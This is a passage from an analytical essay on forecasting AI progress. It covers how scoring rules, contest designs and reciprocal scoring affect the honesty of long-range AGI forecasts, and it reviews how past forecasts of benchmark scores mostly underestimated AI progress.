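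Readers made a similar complaint about Narayanan and Kapoor, who say that restricting AI development is unnecessary and would probably increase the risk of extinction. Englander replied that if nobody can estimate the risk, nobody can be confident that restrictions would increase it. Englander also argued that anyone who requires a policy to work if the risk is negligible should require it to work if the risk is high.

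Narayanan and Kapoor answer part of this in a footnote, where they put the burden of evidence on those who want to restrict freedom. That position doesn't depend on a forecast. A court can acquit someone it thinks is probably guilty, and a government can decline to impose a ban it cannot justify, even if it fears the danger is real. But the presumption only determines who has to produce evidence. It doesn't make inaction safe, and the claim that restrictions would increase the risk is a forecast that needs the same support as any other.

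*A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment* (Hickman, 2024) defends stating numerical probabilities even for events with no clear precedent, because people understand words such as "negligible" very differently. Hickman, who worked for Metaculus, cites its forecast on whether Russia would invade Ukraine before 2023. The probability was 34% in mid-December 2021, 45% in late January and 70% on 11 February, while some newspapers were still saying there would be no invasion. Russia invaded on 24 February. This is a single success, chosen afterwards, on a question for which new evidence arrived every week, so it only weakly supports forecasts of AGI decades ahead. It does show that readers can follow a forecast's changes more easily when it is given as a number than when it is described in words.

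A planner who cannot defend a date can still say which forecast would change the plan. The foundation could announce that it will split its money until it thinks early arrival is more than 59% likely, and then put everything into the fast plan. Critics could dispute the 59% threshold by questioning the assumed benefits, without first agreeing on when AI will arrive.

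## Whether scoring rules can keep long-range forecasters honest

If a foundation will change its plan once the chance of AGI arriving early passes 59%, it depends on forecasters to report that chance honestly. Meteorologists have encouraged honesty since the 1950s by scoring stated probabilities against what later happens. This works for rain because the outcome is known soon and people can agree on whether it rained. Forecasts of AGI may not be checkable for decades, and people may still disagree about the outcome then.

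### How a score rewards honesty

The Brier score is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. A forecaster who says 20% scores 0.64 if the event happens and 0.04 if it doesn't.

Suppose a forecaster believes the probability is p but reports q. The expected penalty is

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = (q − p)² + p(1 − p).

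A forecaster who believes an event has probability p and reports q expects a Brier penalty of p(1 − p) + (q − p)². The first term doesn't depend on the report, and the second is smallest when q = p, so the Brier score is proper. Someone who believes 20% expects a penalty of 0.16 for saying 20% and 0.25 for saying 50%. However, small exaggerations add little, and saying 25% instead of 20% raises the expected penalty by only 0.0025.

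The logarithmic score for a forecast probability q is −ln(q) if the event happens and −ln(1 − q) if it doesn't. It is also proper, so someone who believes the probability is 20% expects a lower penalty for reporting 20% (0.50) than for reporting 50% (0.69). It differs most from the Brier score in how it treats false certainty. If someone reports 0% and the event happens, the Brier penalty is 1, while the logarithmic penalty is infinite.

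To score a whole distribution over arrival dates, one can treat each date t as a separate question: has the milestone arrived by then? If F(t) is the forecaster's probability and T is the actual arrival date, the total penalty is

∫ (F(t) − 1[T ≤ t])² dt,

where 1[T ≤ t] equals 1 once the milestone has arrived and 0 before. Statisticians call this the continuous ranked probability score. It adds up Brier scores, so it is proper too.

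Suppose a platform scores the invented forecaster in this way at the end of every year from 2027 to 2060. The forecaster expects a total penalty of about 6.1 for publishing the honest curve, with its median of 2035, and about 9.0 for publishing a curve of the same shape with a median at the end of 2028. But the earlier curve gets the better score if the milestone arrives by the end of 2033, and the forecaster thinks there is a 42% chance of that. Honest forecasts score better on average over many milestones, but the arrival of AGI is a single milestone.

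### Very small probabilities

If the true probability of a disaster is 0.1% and a forecaster says 1%, the exaggeration adds 0.009², or about 0.00008, to the expected Brier score. Luck on ordinary questions easily hides a penalty this small. A forecaster who correctly gives an event a 30% chance scores 0.09 if it doesn't happen and 0.49 if it does. The standard deviation of that score is 0.18, more than two thousand times the penalty for the exaggeration.

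The error would be easier to see in a long record of equally unlikely events. If 1% were right, 300 independent questions would all resolve "no" only about 5% of the time, so roughly 300 resolved questions without a disaster would begin to expose the exaggeration. Collecting that many would take 300 years at one question a year. Even then, if the true probability were 0.1%, there would be a 26% chance that at least one disaster occurred among the 300 and made the result harder to interpret.

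Switching to the logarithmic score raises the expected penalty for the exaggeration to about 0.007. It also makes luck matter more, because after a single disaster the forecaster who said 0.1% loses about 2.3 points more than the one who said 1%. Hundreds of questions are still needed.

A small difference in probability can change a decision. Under the cost–loss rule, protection that costs 0.5% of the loss is worth buying if the probability of the loss is 1%, but not if it is 0.1%. In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters put the probability of extinction from AI at 0.38%, and AI experts put it at 3%. Yet if either figure were exactly right, the other group's expected Brier score would be less than 0.001 worse.

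### When the score comes late or never

A platform could try to avoid the wait by asking every January whether AGI will arrive that year. If AGI has not arrived before 2035, the hypothetical forecaster's curve implies yearly answers that start at 3% and then stay between 7% and 9%. A colleague who is sure that AGI is impossible answers 0% every time.

Until AGI arrives, yearly scoring favours whoever gives it the lowest chance. At the end of 2034, the colleague has a perfect record and the forecaster has a total Brier penalty of about 0.05. If AGI then arrives in 2035, the totals rise to 0.90 for the forecaster and 1.00 for the colleague. The logarithmic score produces a larger gap, with 3.2 for the forecaster and infinity for the colleague, but it also ranks the colleague first during the eight years when people might have used the ranking.

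If humans went extinct, nobody would be left to score a forecast of extinction. A forecaster who cares only about the score would therefore count only the outcomes in which people survive. If they believe extinction has probability p but report q, their expected penalty under a quadratic scoring rule is (1 − p)q², which is lowest at q = 0 whatever they believe. Forecasts of AGI have a milder version of this problem if its arrival would upset the economy so much that a forecasting prize no longer mattered.

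### Forecasts too vague to grade

Scoring a forecast also requires people to agree on what happened. The investor Nathan Benaich makes predictions in a yearly review of the AI industry and grades them a year later. *State of AI Report 2026* recorded two hits, five partial hits and three misses for the previous year's ten predictions (Benaich, 2026). The report's grading rules call for a named event, a threshold and a deadline (State of AI Report, 2026). But one of the nine new predictions in *AI predictions for 2027* reads in full "AGI 2027," without stating a threshold (State of AI Report, 2026).

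In *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*, the commentator Lee (2026) asks how anyone will grade Benaich's prediction of AGI in 2027, and contrasts it with forecasts by groups that define their milestone first. The prediction could fail under a definition as strict as the Forecasting Research Institute's, even though over a fifth of the researchers in the Cybernews poll thought AGI already existed. Benaich could therefore be scored right or wrong on the same technology, depending on the definition. The Hong Kong outlet etnet supplied its own definition in *2027年AI從「人類的輔助工具」蛻變為「自主決策的實體」*, where it reported that Benaich's review predicts, in a very confident tone, an AGI that surpasses the broad level of human intelligence.

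"AGI 2027" also lacks a probability, so neither the Brier nor the logarithmic score could grade it even if it came with a definition. The 69 older predictions, of which Benaich's team counts 33 as hits, 13 as partial hits and 23 as misses, can't be scored for the same reason. A 48% hit rate would be excellent if each prediction had a 10% chance of coming true, but poor if each had a 90% chance. The team points out that most of the predictions were about unlikely events, but readers can't tell how unlikely the team thought those events were.

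Forecasters who grade their own predictions can also be too generous. In 2021 the team predicted that a small image-recognition model would match the accuracy of the best existing one, 90.88%, with a tenth of its 2.44 billion parameters. A year later the team counted this prediction as correct, although the model it cited had 475 million parameters, about a fifth as many, and scored 89.53%. The team publishes a reason with every verdict, so anyone can see the problem. According to Lee, when a prediction has several conditions, the report now grades it on all of them instead of the easiest.

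Outside graders face the same difficulty. The AI Prophecy Index, a public ledger of 56 forecasts with AI-assisted verdicts, confirms a prediction that big technology companies would reach $100 billion in annual AI revenue by mid-2026. It counts the entire revenue of three cloud businesses, although much of what they sell isn't AI. Even a forecaster's own reading of a question can be unreliable. *hurtling through 2026* (2026) revisits its writer's prediction that AI would not get a paper into a top mathematics journal that year. The writer decided in the summer that the prediction had clearly failed, then looked more closely and found the case more ambiguous.

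A forecasting question can avoid relying on a vague definition by naming a judge. The 2022 tournament asked whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm by 2030 that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk*. Participants had to predict Bostrom's judgment as well as AI progress, but the question will get an answer. A grader can also commit in advance to what would change a verdict, as *situational awareness a two year scorecard* (2026) did when grading an essay that predicted AGI by 2027.

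### Prizes for the winner only

A proper score encourages honesty when forecasters care about their own expected score, but in most contests they care about beating other people. *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions* (Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of two forecasters who think an event is 80% and 90% likely. If both report honestly, the first gets the better score only when the event does not happen, which she thinks has a 20% chance. If she reports 95% instead, she wins whenever it does happen, so her chance of winning rises to 80%. Her expected Brier score gets worse by only 0.0225.

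Some contestants choose their forecasts to win prizes rather than to report what they believe. The winner of a 2017 contest to predict American college basketball games told the organisers that he had modelled both the games and his rivals' likely entries, then searched for the entry most likely to win a prize. *Incentive Problems With Current Forecasting Competitions* (Sempere, 2020) describes the same incentive on general forecasting platforms that reward the top few places.

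A contest to name the closest date for AGI would encourage forecasters to avoid dates that others choose. If the invented forecaster and a hundred rivals all name the end of 2035, each has about a 1% chance of winning a tie-break. If the forecaster names the end of 2034 instead, they win outright if AGI arrives before the middle of 2035, which has a 48% chance on the honest curve. Naming the end of 2036 would work nearly as well. The date that readers see would therefore depend more on the other entries than on what the forecaster believes about AI.

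Witkowski and colleagues prove that no contest that picks its winner by a fixed rule can always make honesty strictly the best strategy. They propose a lottery instead, in which a better score gives a contestant a higher chance of winning. With two contestants, each starts with a 50% chance, then the better scorer gains half the difference between their Brier scores and the other loses the same amount. The forecaster who believes 80% then has a 50.5% chance of winning if she says so and 49.4% if she says 95%. Honesty helps her only slightly, and the winner on a single question is close to random. Another version runs a separate lottery for each of many independent questions and gives the prize to whoever wins the most lotteries. As the number of questions grows, this version becomes more likely to pick the best forecaster.

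Organisers may not want to leave a prize partly to chance, and *WOMAC* (2025) proposes a contest without a lottery because lotteries add noise to the choice of winner. Most platforms still reward the highest score, which *Hedging and Approximate Truthfulness in Traditional Forecasting Competitions* (2024) attributes partly to a folk belief that misreporting brings little advantage. Exaggeration doesn't always make the crowd's forecast worse. Witkowski and colleagues cite a model in which a simple average is more accurate when forecasts are strategic than when they are honest, although they add that better ways of combining forecasts can make good use of honest reports.

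### Asking forecasters to predict one another

When a question will take too long to resolve, an organiser can grade forecasts against other forecasts. *Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) divides people with good track records into separate teams and rewards each person for coming close to the other team's median. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 11/15*, the reasoning is that if all the teams expect one another to aim for accuracy, the most accurate answer is the natural one for them to converge on.

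Karger and colleagues imagine three people who forecast deaths from pandemics over the next century and win a prize if their answers match. Careful work would lead all three to 500 million, but they would win the same prize if they all wrote down zero without doing any work. The careful answer becomes the only stable one if everybody knows that at least one of the three always does the work and everybody expects careful people to reach the same result.

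To test the method, they asked 1,284 people in early June 2021 to forecast ten quantities for the end of the month, such as Covid-19 cases, temperatures and oil prices. People in one group competed for bonuses on their accuracy, and those in another on how closely they matched a panel of superforecasters. A control group knew that chance alone would decide who got a bonus. On a standardized scale where more negative means more accurate, the groups' median results were:

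| Group | Central forecast | Whole range of forecasts |
|---|---|---|
| Graded against the outcome | −0.53 | −0.61 |
| Graded against superforecasters | −0.52 | −0.51 |
| Control | −0.34 | −0.32 |

The method matched ordinary scoring on central forecasts and did slightly worse on the whole range. This is encouraging, but the questions resolved within four weeks. People could look up current figures and make small adjustments, so careful forecasters had good reason to expect similar answers from one another. Bonuses went only to the top five in each scored group, which gave even the people graded on accuracy some reason to gamble.

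In August 2020, Karger and colleagues tried the method on questions that nobody could resolve. Two teams of experienced forecasters estimated how many Americans would die of Covid-19 with and without each of 13 policies. The teams could not communicate, but their rankings of the policies for 2020 had a correlation of 0.83. Later studies supported parts of the ranking, such as the low place of bans on large gatherings. But they found only weak evidence for stay-at-home orders, which the forecasters had rated the best single policy.

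The combined median forecast of total US COVID-19 deaths was 280,000 for 2020 and about 110,000 for 2021. The United States reported nearly 379,000 deaths in 2020 and nearly 317,000 in the first nine months of 2021. Both forecasts were too low, so agreement between good forecasters did not prevent a shared error. In an anonymous survey, seven of 19 forecasters admitted that they had sometimes reported something other than their exact belief, differing from it by 15% on average.

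The method would work less well for AGI. If a forecaster expects AGI in 2029 but thinks the other team's median will be 2040, the forecaster is rewarded for saying 2040. Karger and colleagues reply that people with strong records have no reason to expect bias from one another, but nobody has a record of forecasting AGI. They also worry that a forecaster gains nothing by using private information that the other team lacks. Large teams help when the information is available but obscure. If each of 50 people has a 10% chance of finding an article, there is only a 0.5% chance that they all miss it. But outsiders cannot find an AI company's confidential test results, however many people look.

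Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, recommend reciprocal scoring as a supplement to ordinary scoring. They acknowledge that the gains may be modest and limited to plans one to five years ahead. In AGI forecasting, the method can probably make forecasters work harder and explain their reasoning better, but it cannot distinguish a well-founded consensus from a shared mistake.

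### Whether short-run accuracy carries over

Another option is to score people on questions that resolve soon and trust the most accurate of them about the distant future. The Forecasting Research Institute tried to test this approach using its 2022 tournament, in which 38 of the 172 questions had resolved by 2025. It divided the participants into four groups by their accuracy on these questions and compared the groups' views on the risks to humanity by 2100. The correlations between accuracy and beliefs about risk were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant.

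The best short-run forecasters did not lean noticeably toward either high or low risk, so identifying them would not settle the argument about long-range risk. Short-run skill may still help with long-range questions, but nobody yet knows who is right about 2100. Comparing professions doesn't settle the argument either, because superforecasters and experts answering questions in their own fields had nearly identical scores overall, although the experts did better on AI tests.

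The short-run results also give little reason to defer to any one person. Individual participants clearly beat members of the public but failed to beat two simple rules, one that assumed no change and one that extended the current trend. The median forecast was more accurate than individual forecasts by about one standard deviation. Weak evidence suggested that it beat the no-change rule, but it did not beat the trend rule. Simple rules suit the many questions that concerned unlikely events or slow-moving quantities, but they would not suit a sudden jump in AI capabilities.

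Forecasting skill in one subject may also not carry over to another. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, finds that superforecasters, who have the best record on geopolitics, were among those who most underestimated recent AI progress. Anyone deciding whom to trust about AGI should therefore give more weight to forecasters' scores on AI questions than to their general reputation for accuracy.

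Short-run questions can still test a particular theory of how AI will develop. Suppose a forecaster who expects AGI soon gives an 80% chance that AI will manage a certain month-long project by the end of 2027, and one who expects AGI late gives 40%. If AI succeeds, the odds in favour of the early forecaster's theory double. If it fails, they fall to a third of what they were. This test works only if the two theories give different probabilities of success. If two forecasters agree about every test result until 2030 and disagree only about what remains to be done afterwards, short-run scores can't show which of them is right.

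The tournament's next set of questions resolves in 2030. The results will be its first evidence about accuracy over five to eight years, which is closer to the range that matters for AGI but still well short of 2100.

### Conditional questions

Sarma and colleagues want forecasters to say how their predicted dates would change under different investment, strategic or diplomatic choices, because officials can't learn from a single probability what their decisions would achieve. A platform could ask for the chance of AGI by 2035 if Congress passes a licensing law and the chance if it doesn't. It would then score only the forecast whose condition came true.

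Honest answers to such a pair can mislead. Karger, Monrad and colleagues explain why with mask mandates: governments are likelier to impose them when many people are dying, so a forecaster may expect more deaths with a mandate than without one, even while believing that masks save lives. The same could happen with AI. Suppose fast and slow progress are equally likely, and Congress passes the law with an 80% chance if progress is fast and 20% if it is slow. The law lowers the chance of AGI by 2035 by ten percentage points in either case:

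| | Chance of AGI without the law | With the law |
|---|---|---|
| Fast progress | 80% | 70% |
| Slow progress | 20% | 10% |
| Honest conditional forecast | 32% | 58% |

Progress was fast in most of the futures with a licensing law, so the conditional forecast is 26 points higher with the law than without it. An official who mistook this difference for the law's effect would conclude that licensing speeds up AI progress.

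Karger and colleagues ask what would happen if the government adopted a policy immediately, with everything else held equal. This isolates the policy's effect, but the question never resolves unless the government does adopt the policy at once. They therefore need reciprocal scoring to grade the answers, so their method has the same weaknesses.

### Bets and dated records

A bet gives forecasters a stake without a platform. Someone who bets at even odds that AGI will arrive by 2035 probably thinks the chance is at least 50%. A bet reveals less than a probability distribution does, and the two sides still have to agree on a definition of AGI and a way to settle disputes.

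In a bet on extinction, the person who fears it has to receive the money first. Suppose she gives extinction a 10% chance by the end of 2035, and a sceptic who gives it no chance pays her $100 at the end of 2026. If they both survive, she pays him back. At 4% annual interest, he would want at least $142. She would agree to pay up to $142/0.9, or $158, because she thinks there is a one in ten chance that she will never have to pay. Any sum in between suits them both. But even $158 would give him an annual return of only about 5.2%, which is 1.2 percentage points more than the 4% he would otherwise earn. The ordinary risk that she doesn't repay could easily outweigh that gain.

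Published records cost less and cover more people. They need to keep the original wording and the date of every change, or forecasters could quietly replace old predictions with better ones. A record also helps when a forecast was published with an error. The AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* compares growth in the length of coding tasks that AI completes 80% of the time with the group's earlier projections. Progress was 1.04 times as fast as in a central trajectory from the group's April 2025 model, but only 0.66 times as fast as in the trajectory on its published graph, which contained an error. Readers can see both figures because the group kept the faulty graph and disclosed the mistake.

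The way a forecasting record scores revisions affects what forecasters do. Suppose someone gives an event a 10% chance for the first 300 days of a year and 90% for the last 65, and it happens on the final day. The last forecast alone gets an excellent Brier score of 0.01. The average over the year is 0.67, because the forecast badly misinformed anyone who relied on it for the first ten months. Daily averaging rewards forecasters for changing their minds as soon as they have reason to, rather than waiting until the answer is obvious.

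## Which way forecasts of test scores have erred

Many forecasts of how well AI systems would do on particular tests can now be checked, unlike forecasts of AGI. These tests, called benchmarks, are sets of tasks marked the same way for every system, such as competition mathematics problems or software bugs to fix. The predicted scores were more often too low than too high, which is the opposite of what we would expect if forecasters had a general optimistic bias. Some crowd forecasts came very close, and a few forecasters predicted scores that were too high.

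### Steinhardt's contests

In August 2021 the Berkeley computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt offered prizes for predicting the best AI scores on four benchmarks at the end of June 2022 and in each of the three following years. The contestants came from Hypermind, a platform that typically pays forecasters by a proper scoring rule. Steinhardt (2022), in *AI forecasting one year in*, graded the first set of answers:

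| Benchmark | Task | Forecast for June 2022 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | Competition problems in mathematics | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| MMLU | Multiple-choice exams in many subjects | 57.1% | About 68% |
| Something Something v2 | Recognizing what happens in a video | 73.0% | Somewhat higher |
| CIFAR-10, adversarial version | Recognizing pictures that someone has altered to fool the system | 70.4% | Somewhat lower |

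The MATH and MMLU results both fell in the far upper tail of the contestants' combined forecast distribution. The contestants had expected MATH scores to pass 50% only by 2025, which Steinhardt had already thought surprisingly fast, but AI reached that score three years earlier.

The size of the 2022 error was partly luck, because the 50.3% result came out on the day of the deadline. The previous best score was about 7%, so the forecast of 12.7% would have been too high if the deadline had been a day earlier. This timing did not affect the error in the 2025 forecast.

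Hypermind's software also limited how wide a distribution contestants could enter. Eli Lifland, who took part, later guessed there was a 40% chance that without this limit his 90% interval would have included the MMLU result, but he was 90% sure that the MATH result would still have been above his 95th percentile. Steinhardt had separately paid Samotsvety, a forecasting group with a good record, about $2,500 for a forecast without such limits. Its members had put the MATH result, 50.3%, at about the 75th percentile for 2026, four years after models actually reached that score.

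Some forecasters learned quickly. *AI forecasting two years in* (Steinhardt, 2023) compares Steinhardt's own predictions, published in July 2022, with the results the following June. His median forecast was slightly too high for MATH, where the actual score of 69.6% fell at the 41st percentile of his distribution, and slightly too low for MMLU, where the score fell at the 66th. The Metaculus crowd did a little better. Hypermind's contestants were again far too low on MMLU, even though they had an extra month of news.

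The contest's rules also affect which way a forecast appears to err. Soon after the 2023 deadline, a version of GPT-4 that could write and run code scored 84.3% on MATH. The contest excluded such systems because a program can solve many competition problems by trying a thousand possible answers.

### Why Metaculus looked unbiased

In 2023, Open Philanthropy published an analysis of a larger set of 111 questions, which it had commissioned from Metaculus in 2019. The questions had horizons of six months to more than six years, and 69 had resolved by June 2023. For each resolved question, Open Philanthropy calculated the percentile of the crowd's distribution at which the result fell. If a crowd has no bias and its intervals have the right width, these percentiles should be spread evenly from 0 to 100. Forecasts that are too low shift them toward 100.

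Across all the questions, the percentiles were close enough to even that a statistical test found no bias. When the questions were sorted by subject, however, the crowd had underestimated benchmark scores and overestimated growth in computing power and in the number of research papers. These opposite errors had cancelled out in the overall result. The crowd had also slightly overestimated economic indicators, but by no more than chance could explain.

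The overestimates are weak evidence about AI itself. Some of the computing questions concerned the world's fastest supercomputers, which mostly run scientific simulations, and the number of papers posted in six months depends heavily on conference deadlines. The benchmark questions measured AI more directly, and the forecasts for those were too low.

The crowd did poorly in both directions. Its average logarithmic score was 0.70, compared with 2.17 for all such questions on the site, where a score of zero is no better than spreading the probability evenly over the allowed range. When a forecast was too high, the result was more likely to fall below the crowd's 10th percentile than between the 10th and the 50th, so those distributions were too narrow as well as too high. No outsider had thoroughly checked the analysis, and most of its questions resolved before or just after the release of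 ChatGPT.

### The 2022 tournament

Of the questions that have resolved from the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament, four concerned AI test results. The 169 participants were experts and superforecasters, and the two groups had given the actual outcomes these probabilities:

| Outcome | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| MMLU score | 25.0% | 7.2% |
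| QuALITY score (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

The experts' forecasts for the first three tests were somewhat inaccurate, and the superforecasters' were worse. Both groups expected AI to take much longer than it did to win olympiad gold. According to *hurtling through 2026*, every AI system failed the hardest problem at the 2025 olympiad, but several had perfect scores in 2026.

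Some of the superforecasters' error came from outdated information. In their initial answers on MATH, they gave a 5% chance that the 2024 score would be above 55%. A system had already reached 50.3% by then, and Steinhardt thinks they missed the news, possibly because they were short of time. Experts, who were more likely to have heard about the result, did not make the same mistake.

The participants underestimated AI test scores but overestimated progress in two other technologies, which a general habit of expecting slow progress would not explain. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 (experts) or $4.50 (superforecasters) a kilogram in 2024, but it cost $7.50. They also expected machines to capture at least 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, but the actual figure was 0.01 million. Cheap hydrogen and carbon capture require people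 to build plants, whereas a new AI model can raise a test score the day it comes out.

### Forecasts for 2025

Around the start of 2025, the AI Digest, a website that explains AI progress, asked the public to predict that year's AI results, and 421 people answered. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI, graded the answers together with the AI Digest and the AI Futures Project. Respondents could add an 80% interval to each prediction, and about a third of them gave a usable one.

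| Benchmark | Score when the survey began | Median forecast | Result | 80% intervals that contained the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (open-ended machine-learning problems) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 86.6% |
| SWE-bench Verified (repairing real software) | 55.0% | 88% | 80.9% | 87.0% |
| Cybench (computer-security competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% | 70.0% |
| OSWorld (everyday computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 85.8% |
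| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2.0% | 40% | 40.7% | 76.5% |

The crowd's forecasts were more accurate than the 2021 contest alone would suggest. They were almost exactly right on two benchmarks, too high on one and too low on two. The largest error was on Cybench. Some respondents thought AI companies would avoid publishing high scores on a hacking test because of the attention they would attract, and others said the test was hard without looking at how fast scores were rising.

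The respondents were not typical of AI researchers or the public. Most came through the AI Digest's newsletter and posts on X. Half expected machines that do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030, whereas AI Impacts' respondents did not give such machines a 50% chance until the 2040s. This group expected unusually fast progress and predicted one year of test scores about correctly, which suggests that people with more ordinary views would have made forecasts that were too low.

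Even these forecasters overreacted to good news when OpenAI announced its o3 model during the survey, raising the best reported FrontierMath score from 2% to about 24%. Their median forecast for the end of 2025 was about 30% too low before the announcement and about 10% too high after it. The rise was also smaller than it first appeared, since the 24% was OpenAI's own figure and Epoch AI later measured about 18.7%.

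People who expect AGI very soon can also overestimate progress. The AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports that the group's Jonas Vollmer finished 10th out of 413 in the AI Digest contest and that Kokotajlo finished 41st. Vollmer's least accurate forecast was for SWE-bench Verified and Kokotajlo's was for RE-Bench, and both had expected too much progress. Measured progress in 2025 was also slower than the group's scenario *AI 2027* predicted, at roughly 65% of the predicted pace.

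### The Forecasting Research Institute's panel

A panel with less extreme views has done worse. In November and December 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its experts about the hard problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark. The median expert expected the best score to be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. According to the institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed, matching the forecast for the end of 2030.

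A reader pointed out that this set had only 15 hard problems, so 33% means five correct answers. The four best earlier models had solved one each, for a total of three different problems. A model that solves 14% of such problems on average would get five or more of the 15 right about 5% of the time. Luck could therefore explain some of the jump, especially as companies test many models and the panel's question counts only the best. But the experts had not expected a score like this for years, and later results have not supported their forecasts. Todd, a panel member, puts the score on the benchmark at 53% by the end of 2025, apparently counting a different set of problems or a different model.

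Todd himself predicted faster progress than most forecasters did, but he still underestimated it. In August 2025 he predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030. It scored 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026.

He gives two reasons for his errors. Progress had sped up in 2024, and he often placed his forecasts halfway between the older trend and the newer one, but the newer one continued. He also misread low scores. On many benchmarks, a rise from 2% to 4% takes about as much progress as a rise from 10% to 20%, so a forecaster who adds a fixed number of points each year will guess far too low once the score starts to climb. After a score moves from 2% to 4%, a forecaster should probably expect about 8% next rather than 6%.

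The Forecasting Research Institute's panel seems to have based its forecasts of time horizons on an outdated figure. Between 20 April and 11 May 2026, the institute asked the panel to forecast the longest software task that AI would complete with 80% success by the end of the year. The median forecasts were 3.4 hours for experts, 3.5 for superforecasters and 3 for the public, from a stated baseline of 1.5 hours. According to Todd, AI had already reached three hours in April.

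Starting from 1.5 hours, the experts' median implies that the horizon would double about every seven months, roughly the long-run rate on METR's original 2025 chart. The more recent trend is faster, with a doubling about every four months (Newsroom America, *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks*, 2026). At that pace, a horizon of 1.5 hours at the start of May would reach six hours by the end of December, the figure Todd predicted. The year was not over in early December, but because the question counts the longest horizon that any model reaches, the public's forecast cannot turn out too high if Todd is right about April.

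### Milestones in mathematics

The largest gap between a milestone's forecast date and its apparent date is in mathematics. In a December 2024 survey, AI Impacts asked when AI would solve a major unsolved problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize Problems. Todd reports a median answer of about 2054. In September 2026, OpenAI announced a solution to one of these problems, the Navier–Stokes problem. Mathematicians have not yet validated the proof, and doing so could take years. If it holds, AI reached the milestone about 28 years before the median forecast.

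The Forecasting Research Institute's panel was closer. Murphy and colleagues report that its median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve such a problem, or substantially help to solve one, by 2040. According to LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025), 277 experts answered in August and September 2025. If the chance is the same every year, their forecast implies about 6% a year. A solution within the first year or so would be surprising, but it would not prove that the forecast was bad. Todd had given a 7% chance by December 2027, which he now calls "woefully off".

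Forecasters have also underestimated how quickly AI would improve at forecasting. The benchmark ForecastBench compares AI with people at predicting real events. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* reports that in a survey the Forecasting Research Institute published in February 2026, the median superforecaster expected AI to beat superforecasters on the benchmark by 2028. By July the Institute thought AI had probably drawn level, according to de Neufville's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026). Matching superforecasters is easier than beating them, so AI may still not beat them until close to the predicted date.

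### Narrow intervals and one-sided errors

Overconfidence and directional bias leave different traces in a long record. Suppose results follow a bell curve and someone gives 90% intervals on many questions:

| The forecaster's intervals | Contain the result | Result above the interval | Result below it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right width, right centre | 90% | 5% | 5% |
| Half the right width | 59% | 20.5% | 20.5% |
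| Right width, centred one standard deviation too low | 74% | 26% | Under 1% |
| Half the right width and centred too low | 40% | 57% | 3% |

The number of misses alone cannot separate the two mistakes. One has to count how many fall on each side.

In late 2024, the computer scientist Nicholas Carlini asked his readers 30 questions about AI in 2027 and 2030, on topics from the price of AI companies to laundry robots, and requested a 90% interval for each quantity. In *AI forecasting retrospective*, Carlini (2025) concluded from the spread of the answers, before any results were in, that readers were probably overconfident, with intervals that were too narrow.

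Disagreement alone can reveal that a group is overconfident. Suppose half of the group says that AI will prove between 0 and 10 important theorems, and the other half says between 20 and 50. Whatever happens, at least half of the intervals will miss, although the forecasters expected only a tenth to miss. The disagreement does not show which half is wrong, so it cannot show whether the group expects progress too soon or too late. Carlini's questions concern 2027 and 2030, so none had come due by early December 2026, and he does not appear to have published any grades.

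In the AI Digest survey, about 81% of the usable benchmark intervals contained the outcome, almost exactly the intended 80%. This suggests the respondents' intervals were about wide enough, but those who gave intervals may have been more careful than those who didn't. There were also only five outcomes, so another surprise like Cybench would have lowered the figure for all respondents at once.

Forecasts in Steinhardt's 2021 contest probably erred in both width and direction. The software forced some intervals to be too narrow, and scores on both language benchmarks came out above the forecast intervals. Samotsvety's forecast is better evidence of a directional error, because its forecasters could make their distribution as wide as they liked and still centred it far too low.

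### Does "too late on tests" mean "too late on AGI"?

If forecasters keep underestimating test scores, that is some evidence that their AGI dates are too late as well. How strong the evidence is depends on how the tests were chosen, how independent they are, and how far success on them is from AGI.

People ask forecasters about tests that AI currently fails, since there is little point in forecasting a score that is already near 100%. When Steinhardt's group released MATH, someone told them the test was pointless because AI was nowhere near being able to do it. A low score on a new test can mean that the task is hard, or that few people have tried it. A reader of Steinhardt's grading recalled that researchers had tried only a couple of models on MATH when the contest began, and suggested using the history of other new tests as a reference class, such as LAMBADA, a language test on which the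 best score rose from 7.3% to 49% within a year. A first serious attempt can't bring a similar quick gain on AGI, because companies are already working on it as hard as they can.

The forecasters knew that the tests were new, so this selection does not excuse their errors. But it does limit what those errors show about forecasts of AGI. The forecasters underestimated how fast AI would master tasks on which researchers had just begun to test it, and a forecast of AGI is not about such a task.

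Results on related tests also move together, so a long list of misses contains less evidence than it seems to. Epoch AI notes that scores on its five graded benchmarks are strongly correlated, perhaps because they all reflect one general ability. If n results have an average correlation of ρ with one another, they are worth about

n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ)

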